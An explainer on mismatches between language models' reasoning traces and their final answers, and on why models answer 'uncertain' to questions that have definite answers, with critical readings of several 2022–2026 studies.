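# When a language model's final answer does not match its reasoning, and why it says "maybe" to clear-cut questions

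## What does it mean for a model's reasoning and answer to disagree?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, often writes out its reasoning before it answers a question. The answer usually matches that reasoning, but a model can also reach one conclusion and then state another. Sometimes the reasoning settles the question and the model still answers "maybe", "unknown" or "uncertain".

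### One token at a time

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe how a model produces them one at a time. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. In their example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for".

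The software can pick the next token in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" would come next about a third of the time. When sampling, the software divides the scores by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. A low temperature makes the most probable token more likely. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.95.

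The model uses its own earlier output as context for the next prediction, just as it uses the user's question. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, points out that researchers can stop a model partway, edit what it has written and restart it, and that the restarted model cannot tell the edited text from its own.

A model produces a short answer through the same cycle. To have a model classify a sentence as positive or negative, Jurafsky and Martin compare the probabilities of those two words as the next token. The final answer is therefore a new prediction. The reasoning before it changes the probabilities, often by a lot, but no step in the cycle copies the last line of the reasoning into the answer.

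### Reasoning before the answer

Written-out reasoning is usually called chain-of-thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defined it as a series of intermediate steps "that lead to the final answer", and got models to produce it by putting worked examples in the prompt. This definition assumes that the steps lead to the answer, but they may not. The text a model writes on one particular question is a reasoning trace. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It will typically find the third side first (13 cm), then add up the three sides (30 cm).

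Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write at length before replying without any special prompt. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides these models' output into two parts. The thinking draft is the long working text, in which the model may backtrack, try alternatives and reach several provisional conclusions. The answer stage is the reply that follows, which contains an optional short explanation and then the final answer. When the final answer is a fixed choice such as "True" or "B", it is also called the label, and benchmarks normally score only the label.

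The programmer Armin Ronacher stresses that the draft is ordinary text from the same model, separated from the reply by a special marker, though the two look very different to a user. Companies often hide the draft, whose contents OpenAI calls "internal reasoning tokens". According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, developers who use Claude never receive the raw draft. They get a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models, no text at all. This makes mismatches harder to study from outside the company. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) had to drop GPT-5.4 from a comparison because it returned no reasoning traces under the default settings, and had only summaries for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a summary disagrees with an answer, the summary may be inaccurate.

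### A worked example

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JustLogic*, a computer-generated test of deduction, illustrate their format with this puzzle (slightly reworded here):

- Either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark. (*p* or *q*)
- If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus. (if *p* then *r*)
- If dogs can bark, then fertilizers contain phosphorus. (if *q* then *r*)

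The model has to decide whether "fertilizers contain phosphorus" is true, false or uncertain, using only the premises and assuming they are true. The answer is "True". The premises don't establish which of *p* and *q* holds, but *r* follows from either one.

Now suppose a model responds like this:

> The first premise gives *p* or *q*. If *p* holds, then *r* holds. If *q* holds, then *r* holds. At least one of them holds, so *r* holds in every case.
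>
> Answer: Uncertain

A model can reason flawlessly and then give a label that contradicts its reasoning. Suppose the reasoning supports "True" and, just after writing "Answer:", the model gives "True" a probability of 0.55, "Uncertain" 0.40 and "False" 0.05 (the numbers are made up). Greedy decoding would produce "True" every time. Sampling would produce "Uncertain" in two out of five responses at a temperature of 1, and still in about one out of three at 0.5. If "Uncertain" had the highest probability, greedy decoding would produce the mismatch every time.

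Let *x* be the prompt, *c* the trace and *y* the label. The model first draws *c* from p(*c* | *x*) and then draws *y* from p(*y* | *x*, *c*). Because the second distribution also depends on the prompt, the model can use the question to produce the label without using the trace. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) names the two extremes stepwise reasoning, where the answer depends only on the written step, and skip-step reasoning, where it depends only on the question.

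### Four kinds of mismatch

A mismatch is a case in which the conclusion of the trace, stated or implied, differs from the final answer. On the *p*-or-*q* puzzle it can take these forms:

| Kind of mismatch | Where the trace ends up | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, wrong label | *r* holds in every case | False |
| Faulty reasoning, right label | No premise asserts *p* or *q* by itself, so both are false, and so is *r* | True |
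| Definite reasoning, hedged label | *r* holds in every case | Uncertain |
| Hedged reasoning, definite label | Nobody can tell which of *p* and *q* holds, so *r* is open | True |

*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) documents cases where a model reasons correctly but gives the wrong final answer. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 logic problems that required seven operations in a row. In one run of 300 problems it got 34 wrong, and a program check of those traces showed that each time the model had correctly computed "True" at the last step and then answered "False". The error rate hardly changed with temperature (57 out of 900 at zero, 51 out of 900 at 1), so random sampling does not explain these errors. Still, when the researchers reran 31 problems the model had previously got wrong, it got only 46% wrong again at temperature zero. The overall error rate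 therefore looks more stable than the set of problems the model gets wrong.

Barez and colleagues use the term "silent error correction" for faulty reasoning with a right label. In their triangle example, a model might miscalculate the third side as 16 cm, then a few lines later add "the hypotenuse length of 13" without acknowledging the change. A reader who followed the written steps literally would get the wrong perimeter, while the model gets the right one. Such mismatches can even help. Xiong and colleagues point out that a draft sometimes contains the right conclusion in the middle and a wrong one at the end, in which case the answer stage may do well to ignore the ending. By contrast, when a bad argument for *r* is followed by "True", the trace and the label agree, and only the argument is wrong.

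On this puzzle, a trace that reaches a definite conclusion but ends in a hedged label is also a case of sound reasoning with a wrong label. It deserves separate treatment because a hedge looks like caution, while "False" would look like a mistake. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) observes that earlier research mostly took "Unknown" as evidence that a model abstains when it should. The paper reports traces that reach the correct conclusion and still end in "Unknown".

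In the reverse case, the reasoning is hedged but the label is definite, so anyone who reads only the answer misses the doubt. It is also easy to see this mismatch where there is none. A trace may consider "perhaps only *p* holds" and "this might be undetermined" before it concludes *r*. Whether the reasoning and label disagree depends on that conclusion, so Santano's definition rightly counts the earlier hedging as normal deliberation.

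### Two meanings of "maybe"

Without the puzzle's third premise, *r* still follows if *p* holds, but nothing follows about *r* if only *q* holds. The correct label is then "uncertain", and a model could give it with complete confidence, because the label describes the premises. Chen and colleagues define it this way, for statements that the premises neither support nor contradict. But people also say "maybe" when they have lost track of a long proof, and then the word describes their own doubt.

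Statisticians make a related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, inherent in the task or the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes a model that knows the answer but still gives varied responses, because the question is ambiguous or the answer has several correct phrasings. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that work on language models often overlooks the distinction. The distinction applies only roughly to "maybe" answers, since nothing in the shortened puzzle is random and one more premise would settle it.

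A one-word label such as "uncertain" doesn't show whether the model is unsure or is claiming that the question has no definite answer. If a test offers only "true", "false" and "uncertain", an unsure model has no other way to express doubt. Ling and colleagues asked models that had answered "Unknown" to true-or-false questions whether the cause was their own incapability or an objectively unanswerable question. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases. That explanation was wrong, because every question had a definite answer. It is also weak evidence of what "Unknown" meant when the model first wrote it, since a model's explanation of its own label is also generated text.

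Whether a hedge is a mistake depends on whether the question is clear-cut, which here means that the evidence supplied gives it one definite answer, however hard that answer is to find. Deduction puzzles with a dozen premises can be clear-cut even though many people get them wrong; the volunteers Chen and colleagues tested averaged 73%. A question that anyone could answer from ordinary knowledge may not be clear-cut. For example, if the only evidence is the three premises above, the right answer to whether dogs can bark is "Uncertain".

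### Consistency and faithfulness

Consistency means that the trace and the label agree. For a single response it is a yes-or-no matter: extract the conclusion of the trace, extract the final answer, and compare. The consistency rate is the share of responses that pass,

consistency rate = (number of responses in which the trace's conclusion equals the label) ÷ (number of responses).

A model's reasoning and answer can agree even when both are wrong. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which uses a second model to judge consistency, instructs the judge to accept reasoning that computes 1 + 1 = 3 as long as the answer is also 3. *CORA* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses a broader definition of inconsistency. It also counts a response as inconsistent when the reasoning gives no substantive evidence for the answer, so its rates are not directly comparable with those from a check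 for contradiction alone. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-consistency" mainly to mean agreement between a model's responses to related inputs, such as two phrasings of one question.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to name the factors that made a causal difference and correctly describe how they worked together, but not to list every internal computation. Wang and colleagues report that the field has no agreed definition of faithfulness. They treat consistency as a weak form of it, whereas Santano keeps the two separate.

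It is safer to keep consistency and faithfulness separate because they are tested differently. Anyone with the full response can check whether the reasoning and the answer are consistent, since both are text. Faithfulness concerns how the reasoning relates to the computation behind the answer, so testing it takes an experiment or a look inside the model.

Wang and colleagues show the gap with arithmetic. They train small models on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96 (the numbers wrap around at 97). If all the training chains are correct, a model could learn to compute 96 from either the middle step or the original expression, and its output on correct chains would look the same. Something similar could happen with the fertilizer puzzle. Many fertilizers do contain phosphorus, so a model might answer "True" from memory after writing out a case analysis it didn't use. The response would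 be correct and consistent, but its trace would be unfaithful.

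## How often does the final answer contradict the reasoning before it?

Published estimates range from under 1% to 38% of responses. Much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers count as a disagreement, and some comes from measurement errors. For multiple-choice questions in English, the rate is probably around 1% to 3%, though some models have higher rates on certain tasks.

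### Three ways to find a mismatch

The most flexible method is to have a second language model, the judge, read the whole response and assess whether the answer follows from the reasoning. Santano used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, after testing it on 60 transcripts with known labels, about half of which contained a planted fault. In that test, 96% of the transcripts it flagged were faulty, but it caught only 71% of the faulty ones. Cheaper judges caught fewer, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 63% and DeepSeek V4 Flash at 39%.

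The 96% won't hold for ordinary transcripts, where mismatches are much rarer. If 20 of 1,000 responses have real mismatches, a judge that catches 71% of them flags 14. If it also wrongly flags an assumed 3% of the other 980, that adds 29 false alarms, and two out of three flags are wrong. The judge flagged none of Santano's 15 consistent transcripts, but 15 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate well above 3%.

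Judges are also inconsistent. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), two passes by the same judge over the same traces agreed 89.5% of the time on whether the conclusion followed from the reasoning. If the true mismatch rate is 2%, a single pass at that level of consistency is mostly noise, so someone has to read the flagged cases.

A second method removes the final answer and has another model infer it from the reasoning. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) did this with some 65,000 traces from six models. Llama-4-Scout read the question and the remaining text, then chose an option or marked the trace "inconclusive". Any result other than the original answer counted as a mismatch. In English, 0.9% to 3.1% of responses were mismatches, depending on the model. The rates were higher in most other languages, up to 13.3% in Korean, but the researchers machine-translated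 those traces into English first, which may have added errors.

Hiding the label keeps it from influencing the reader, but the reader can still answer the question from its own knowledge. The questions were factual, mostly about history and politics, so a reader that knows the right option may pick it even when the trace argues for a wrong one. The response then counts as a mismatch even though its trace and label agree. This could partly explain why the English rates rose to between 3% and 13% among wrong answers. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that the models were unsure in those cases, which is also plausible.

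The reader's choice matched the human consensus on only 62.5% of the 24 traces used to check it. Those traces were presumably harder than average, because a reader that misread a third of all traces would have produced far more than 3% mismatches. Still, this check is a weak basis for telling a mismatch rate of 1% from one of 3%.

In the third method, a program recomputes every step and compares the last value with the label. This removes the judge's opinion from the measurement, but it only works when the steps have a rigid form, as in arithmetic or formal logic. It doesn't work for an argument about what a medical study found.

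People can also read the traces themselves, though rarely many of them. In *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023) read ChatGPT's reasoning on inferences such as whether "Her brother was singing" implies "Someone was singing". ChatGPT gave a correct explanation and then a wrong decision in 1.86% of cases, apparently one case out of about 55. In another 23.6%, it gave a wrong explanation and then a correct decision, which isn't necessarily a mismatch.

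The 38% figure comes from *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, which used puzzles where the model must infer a rule from examples. A judge scored how well each reasoning trace showed an understanding of the underlying concept. The figure includes every correct answer with flawed reasoning and every wrong answer with sound understanding. It would therefore include a case where the model understands the rule, makes a mistake applying it and reports the result, even though the final answer matches the trace.

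### What can look like a mismatch

Models can write only a limited number of tokens, and a long reasoning trace can use them up before the model reaches an answer. In *Hob-VL* (2026), a test of yes-or-no reasoning about images, a GLM model with thinking switched on gave 827 invalid responses, 826 of which had hit the limit. If a scoring program takes the last number or option in an unfinished response as the answer, it may pick up an intermediate value, and the response will look like good reasoning with a wrong answer even though the model never answered.

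Scoring programs can also fail to read complete responses. In the same test, DeepSeek gave 639 invalid responses and Gemini 184, and most of these were complete but in a form the program couldn't read. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) reports that this happens more often when models explain before answering. One model, Qwen-VL, often wrapped its answer in code formatting or wrote that none of the options fit. A strict program discards such responses, while a lenient one may record an option that the model had mentioned only to reject.

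The order of the answer and the explanation also matters. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a prompt asks for the answer first, the model chooses a label before writing any reasoning. If the explanation then supports a different answer, the response contradicts itself, but the cause is a bad first guess, since the model had not yet written a conclusion that it could ignore.

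In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), moving the answer ahead of the reasoning changed 39 of 500 predictions. The new order helped in this case, correcting 29 errors and introducing eight. In a related setup, 16 of 500 reasoning-first responses ended before giving an answer, compared with none of the answer-first responses.

### The Novel Operator Test

Rao and colleagues, who used the third method, provide the clearest evidence that a model can reason correctly and then give the wrong label. They asked models to apply nine Boolean operators, which take two true-or-false inputs and return true or false. Four are standard (AND, OR, XOR and IF-THEN). Another four (BLIF, TARN, QUEX and DREM) have invented names and unfamiliar rules, which the prompt defines in a truth table. The ninth, ZENT, is XOR under an invented name, so comparing the two shows whether the name alone makes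 a difference.

BLIF, for example, returns True only when its first input is true and its second is false. Suppose A is true, B is false and C is true, and the problem is (A BLIF B) BLIF C. The first step gives True, so the second is True BLIF True, which gives False. This chain has a depth of 2 because it applies an operator twice. The test goes up to depth 10 and covers five models.

The accuracy figures for the longer chains convert into these error counts, out of 450 problems at each depth:

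| Depth | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| 7 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 59 |

The fifth model, QwQ-32B, took only depths 7 and 10 in this range and scored between 86% and 94%.

In Claude's 31 errors at depth 7, as in the 34 from the separate run described earlier, the trace correctly reaches "True" but the label is "False". Llama made more errors, but in at least some of them there was no reasoning for the label to contradict. When it got QUEX wrong at depth 9, its responses averaged two tokens, compared with 340 when it got QUEX right.

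All of Claude's errors were on problems whose answer was "True". Only about half the problems had that answer, so chance can't explain the pattern. Ten of the errors involved ZENT, eight IF-THEN, eight DREM and five TARN. An unfamiliar name alone seems to impair Claude's reasoning at this depth, because it got 10 of 50 ZENT problems wrong and none of the 50 XOR problems, although the two operators have the same truth table. Rao and colleagues conclude from the wider test that an unfamiliar name alone doesn't have this effect.

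The pattern also appeared in chains that mixed different operators, at depths of 3, 5 and 7. Claude made 19 errors on these chains, and in 17 of them the reasoning was correct but the final label was wrong.

Next, the researchers put the 31 faulty traces into new conversations and asked Claude and GPT-4o what value the last step had produced. Claude answered correctly for all 31 and GPT-4o for 30. The conclusion was therefore clear from the text, even to the model that had contradicted it.

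The researchers also found that their limit on response length had exaggerated the effect of the unfamiliar name ZENT. With responses capped at 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR at depth 5 but only 44% on ZENT, because it wrote more when working with ZENT and reached the limit. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100% on ZENT.

### Did Claude write the label first?

Rao and colleagues attribute the mismatches to a structural property of generating text one token at a time. That explanation seems too broad, because GPT-4o and o3-mini generate text the same way and scored at least 98% on every group of operators from depth 6 to depth 10, and Claude largely recovered at depth 8. The researchers also suggest, but didn't test, that depth 7 is where the chain first becomes too long for Claude to extract the answer reliably, and that Claude may switch to a more cautious strategy on longer chains.

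A more mundane possibility is that Claude gave its label first and then showed its working. The standard prompt told models to answer with only "True" or "False". GPT-4o often did, but Claude's wrong responses at depth 7 averaged about 348 tokens. Opening with the label and then reasoning would be a natural way to partly follow the instruction. Rao and colleagues describe the opposite order, with the wrong answer coming after the reasoning chain. Their explanation depends on that order, but the prompt didn't require it.

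Suppose Claude sometimes opened with a guess of "False" and then worked through the steps correctly. When the answer was "True", the response would have correct steps and a wrong label. The guess would go unnoticed when it was right, so all the errors would fall on problems whose answer was "True", which is what happened. The rereading experiment would also come out the same way, because the last step is correct whether the label comes before or after it.

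Claude can't usually have answered by guessing, since guessing would not get 99% of ten-step chains right. It would also have to guess more often at depth 7 than at depth 8, for no obvious reason, though the researchers' own explanation has a similar gap. A prompt that walked Claude through the truth table and put the answer line last removed the errors, but both explanations predict that result. A better test would change only the position of the label. Rao and colleagues did run a prompt that asked for reasoning first and a marked final answer second, but only on GPT-4o at depths 2 and 5.

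The 31 errors show that a model can write a correct chain of reasoning and a contradictory label in the same response. They are weaker evidence that a model can finish the reasoning and then misreport its result.

### Right solutions that don't become the answer

Reasoning models can also reach a correct solution in a long thinking draft and then fail to give it as their final answer. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, studied this in quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits and so are cheaper to run. They gave 500 competition-style mathematics problems to a small model with 1.5 billion parameters and had GPT-5 sort its errors, using a prompt they had tuned until GPT-5 agreed with human labels over 95% of the time.

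At full precision, the model got 72 problems wrong. In 19 of those (26%), it had reached the correct solution in its reasoning but didn't give it as the final answer. After compression to 3 bits by a method called AWQ, it got 265 wrong, 139 of them (52%) after reaching the correct solution. Such errors therefore rose from about 4% to 28% of all 500 problems. This was an extreme case, as two other aggressive compression methods produced 39 and 64 such errors, and larger models were generally less affected.

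To find the cause, Lotfi and colleagues fed the same text to the full and compressed versions and compared their probabilities for the next token. The two differed most at words like "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of thought, and least at mathematical symbols. They then lowered the scores of 50 such words during generation. This cut the number of abandoned solutions by up to 58% in the 3-bit model, while lowering the scores of 50 random tokens didn't reduce it. The compressed model apparently abandoned at least some solutions because it kept returning to questions it had already answered.

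Many of these errors may not be mismatches, however. If a model reaches the right solution in its reasoning but then replaces it with a wrong one, its wrong final answer matches the end of the reasoning. The category also includes cases where the model keeps reasoning and never gives an answer. It measures how often a model reaches a correct solution but doesn't give it as its final answer, which is a broader problem than a final answer that contradicts the reasoning.

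In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) gave three models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. After each stretch of a model's draft, they inserted the full correct solution, worded as if the model had just thought of it, and let the model continue.

The models often spent thousands of tokens doubting or discarding the solution. In one case, a model took nearly 3,000 tokens to accept the right answer, and did so only because it seemed to be short of time. On one especially hard problem, no model confidently settled on the correct answer even with the solution in its draft. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues don't give an overall rate of rejection. Their experiment is also a poor guide to what happens when a model finds a solution by itself, because the inserted text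 didn't come from the model's earlier reasoning, and some suspicion of a finished proof that suddenly appears is reasonable.

*Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026) describes a case that is closer to a true mismatch. The model checked its answer, showed that it was wrong, noted the contradiction and submitted the answer anyway.

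### Rates on the models of 2026

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are old models, and there is little evidence on newer ones. The closest is Santano's scan, which covered Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the open model gpt-oss-120b on several safety tests. The judge marked between 0% and 26% of responses as inconsistent, depending on the model and the test. Rates were generally higher on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended moral dilemmas, where they were about 1% for Gemini and DeepSeek.

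Most of the flagged responses didn't contradict themselves. The judge usually flagged a response because it considered the reasoning too thin to have produced the answer, or because there was no reasoning. One flagged DeepSeek response, for example, had an empty trace and the answer "(B) No". The 26% was Gemini's rate on questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from. Its traces for those questions were only summaries, which tend to look thin.

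Actual reversals were fewer, and some of the flags are debatable. In one case, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning ended with a plan for "a brief refusal", and the model then briefly refused. The judge still marked the response inconsistent, with high confidence, because the reasoning had also considered offering some general guidance. In another case, Gemini's reasoning summary first leaned towards "pretraining" as the source of a text and ended by leaning towards "evaluation", but Gemini then answered "pretraining". That looks like a reversal, if the summary is accurate.

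*Hob-VL* reports a 36% conflict rate for the GLM model with thinking on, but this measures conflicts between answers to paired questions and doesn't compare answers with traces. No one appears to have published a rate of outright contradictions between trace and label, confirmed by a program or human readers, for any model released in 2026.

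## Do models answer "unknown" to questions they can settle?

Models sometimes answer "unknown" to questions they can settle, but less often than their overall rate of "unknown" answers suggests. In the main experiment on the subject, three models gave this answer to about a third of a large set of true-or-false logic questions, all of which had definite answers. They could probably have solved between 15% and 32% of the questions they answered this way. In most of the other cases, the model seems to have searched for a proof, missed it and concluded that none existed.

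### Adding an "Unknown" option

Ling and colleagues asked the same logic questions in two ways. In the first, the model had to say whether a statement was true or false given some facts. In the second, it could also answer "Unknown" if the facts left the statement undetermined. In both, the model was asked to reason step by step first. Every question had a definite answer, so "Unknown" was always wrong.

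Each model answered 500 questions, half true and half false, from each of two collections, FLD and FOLIO. FLD consists of computer-generated deduction puzzles with nonsensical content, such as "If some person is an adventure it entrenches meningoencephalitis". FOLIO's puzzles are in more natural English and need fewer steps, and their third option was "Uncertain".

With the third option available, the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points. The rate depended heavily on the puzzles and, for FLD, on the model:

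| Questions | Model | Answerable questions that got "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| FLD | GPT-5.4-nano | 69.4% |
| FLD | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.4% |
| FLD | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 38.6% |
| FOLIO | All three | 15.4% to 22.2% |
| Four-option tests | All three | 7.4% or less |

The last row comes from four multiple-choice tests, on science, medicine, logic and a mix of academic subjects, where "Unknown" was added as a fifth option. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Difficulty alone can't explain the contrast, because the models rarely chose "Unknown" even on the logic test, LogiQA, where they got only 50.6% to 73.4% right without that option.

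However, the two comparisons differ in more than the number of options. For the true-or-false questions, Ling and colleagues also changed the instruction from "true or false" to "true, false, or undetermined". For the multiple-choice questions, they only added "E. Unknown" to the list. The tasks also differ, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question by picking the most likely option without proving anything. If it hasn't found a proof either way for a true-or-false statement, it may have no reason to prefer either answer.

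Research on medical questions also suggests that models don't favor every hedging option. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and added the option "I abstain". Models rarely chose it, even when they weren't shown the question. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that adding an explicit abstention option does make models abstain more on medical questions, and has far more effect than tampering with the input. But it also finds that even accurate models often fail to abstain when they are uncertain.

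There is also some doubt about which models Ling and colleagues tested. A partner company supplied them from its own hardware, and the researchers disclose that these models performed very differently from the public versions, for reasons still under investigation. The percentages may therefore not hold for the public versions. The comparison with and without the option is still informative, because the same models took the test both ways.

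### Changing the label, the order and the difficulty

Ling and colleagues then varied the third option. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. The models chose even random words, "Triangular" and "Cerulean", almost as often as "Unknown". The rate stayed within 6.2 points of the original for every combination of model and puzzle collection. The researchers conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers the hedging, whatever the option means.

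That conclusion goes too far. The instruction still included the words "true, false, or undetermined", so a model could easily work out what "Triangular" stood for. The experiment shows that models can handle a strange label. To show that a meaningless third option causes hedging, the researchers would have had to pair the random words with the original true-or-false instruction.

Other changes had little effect. Moving "Unknown" to first or second place changed the rate by at most 4.1 points. Relabelling the three answers as A, B and C changed it by at most 6.3 points, so the layout of multiple-choice questions doesn't explain why models hedge on them so rarely. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 added at most 7.4 points.

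The model also tended to repeat its hedges. When the researchers asked each hedged question three more times, it answered "Unknown" all three times in 66.1% of cases, compared with about 8.2% if it were equally likely to hedge on every question. The difference rules out random noise, but it doesn't show whether the model hedges out of habit or because it can't solve particular problems, since a model that misses a difficult proof once will often miss it again.

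Models hedged more on FLD problems that needed more proof steps (correlation 0.32). But they could hedge more than 20% of the time even on problems with one to three steps, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. A short proof can still be hard to find, though. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) audited FLD×2, a version of FLD, and found that about three quarters of the facts in a typical problem are distractors.

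### How many of the answers did the models know?

Ling and colleagues tested whether the models could have answered by continuing the conversation after each hedge and asking for "True" or "False". The models got about 66% right. Guessing would get 50%, so the models could evidently settle some of the questions they had hedged on.

The researchers turn this into an estimate by assuming that there are only two kinds of hedged question. The model knows the answer to a share *a* of them and always gets those right. On the rest it guesses, and is right half the time. So

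0.66 = *a* + (1 − *a*) × ½, which gives *a* = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32.

By this estimate, the models could settle about 32% of the questions they hedged on. The figure ranges from about 5% to 67% across the six combinations of model and puzzle collection. The lowest figure is for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, the combination with by far the most hedging. The model got 52.5% right when it had to choose, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

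The 32% estimate assumes that the guesses are right exactly half the time, so it isn't the strict lower bound that Ling and colleagues call it. A model that hasn't found a proof may still have clues. If these make its guesses right 60% of the time, the estimate drops to 15%. If the puzzles mislead it and its guesses are right only 40% of the time, the estimate rises to 43%.

The follow-up message also helped the models. It told them to pay more attention and that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors", which implies that "Unknown" was wrong. The models then wrote out new reasoning, so some of the correct answers may come from proofs they found only on the second attempt. Those answers would show that the models could solve the questions, but not that they already had the answers when they replied "Unknown".

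The original comparison gives a cleaner estimate, because the models had neither a hint nor a second attempt. Hedging on 34.5% of questions lowered their accuracy by 19.8 points. If accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the models must have got about 57% (19.8 ÷ 34.5) of the hedged questions right when there was no third option. The same formula then implies that they knew the answers to only about 15% of the hedged questions.

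Guessing could also explain the result that Ling and colleagues consider their clearest case against genuine uncertainty, in which GPT-5.4-nano seems to abandon many questions it could answer. It got 61.9% of the FLD questions right without the third option, yet hedged on 69.4% with it. A model that solved 24% of the questions and guessed on the other 76% would also score about 62%. If it hedged whenever it had no proof, it would hedge on 76%, slightly more than GPT-5.4-nano did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 78.4% without the option, which would mean guessing on about 43% of questions, and it hedged on 42.4%. This arithmetic treats every error as an unlucky guess, so the close match may be partly coincidence. Still, both models hedged about as often as one would expect if they hadn't found a proof.

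The models' own explanations fit this too. They attributed nearly all their hedges to the question being unanswerable, and Ling and colleagues conclude that the models deny an ability they have. But if a model has overlooked a fact and written that the facts are insufficient, "unanswerable" matches its reasoning and doesn't show that it had an answer and withheld it.

### "Uncertain" on JustLogic

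JustLogic, the deduction test that supplied the fertilizer puzzle, always includes "Uncertain" as an option, and it is the correct answer to 34.9% of the questions. Chen and colleagues break down the results by correct answer. The table covers the six models that took the full test of 1,050 questions, and the last column follows from their figures:

| Model | All questions answered "Uncertain" | Correct where "Uncertain" is right | Correct where "True" or "False" is right | Hedged where "True" or "False" is right |
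|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.0% | 95.6% | 85.1% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 93.7% | 75.7% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 92.9% | 51.0% | 35% |
| Llama3-70B | 56.3% | 96.2% | 47.6% | 35% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.0% | 67.8% | 52.4% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 94.3% | 29.0% | 53% |

Every model except Llama3-8B answered "Uncertain" too often. GPT-4o-mini answered "Uncertain" to more than half of the clear-cut questions. GPT-5.5 did so on far fewer, but almost all its errors on these questions were "Uncertain" answers rather than mix-ups of "True" and "False".

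Larger problems seem to make this worse, at least for OpenAI's older reasoning model o1. It answered "Uncertain" to nine of the ten problems at the largest size, where the proof combines seven separate arguments, though it was tested on only 70 questions in all. Chen and colleagues also noticed that o1 often wrote shorter answers to the larger problems than to medium-sized ones.

The high scores on "Uncertain" questions are weaker evidence of reasoning than they look, because of how Chen and colleagues built the test. For a "True" or "False" question, they ask about the argument's conclusion or its negation, so the statement always appears in the premises. For an "Uncertain" question, they use a sentence on a similar topic from outside the argument. A model can therefore spot most "Uncertain" questions by checking whether the statement appears in the text. A simple program that only makes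 this check separates "Uncertain" questions from the others with 89.2% accuracy.

The wording also gives a clue to the correct answer. Chen and colleagues put nearly all "True" and "False" statements into phrases such as "The claim that … holds true", but only 37.9% of the "Uncertain" ones. A set of rules that uses such regularities and has access to the symbols behind the sentences scores 79.6% on the whole test, better than seven of the ten models they evaluated.

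Chen and colleagues suggest that this flaw is related to the models' preference for "Uncertain". The flaw may well explain why even GPT-4o-mini scores 94.3% on those questions. But it doesn't explain why models answer "Uncertain" to clear-cut questions, where the statement does appear in the premises and the shortcut would lead a model away from that answer. Those mistakes look more like failures to connect the premises.

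### Failed proofs

A model often answers "uncertain" because it looked for a proof and didn't find one. If it overlooked a step, it gives that answer even though the facts settle the question. This is a reasoning error and doesn't necessarily mean the model was reluctant to commit.

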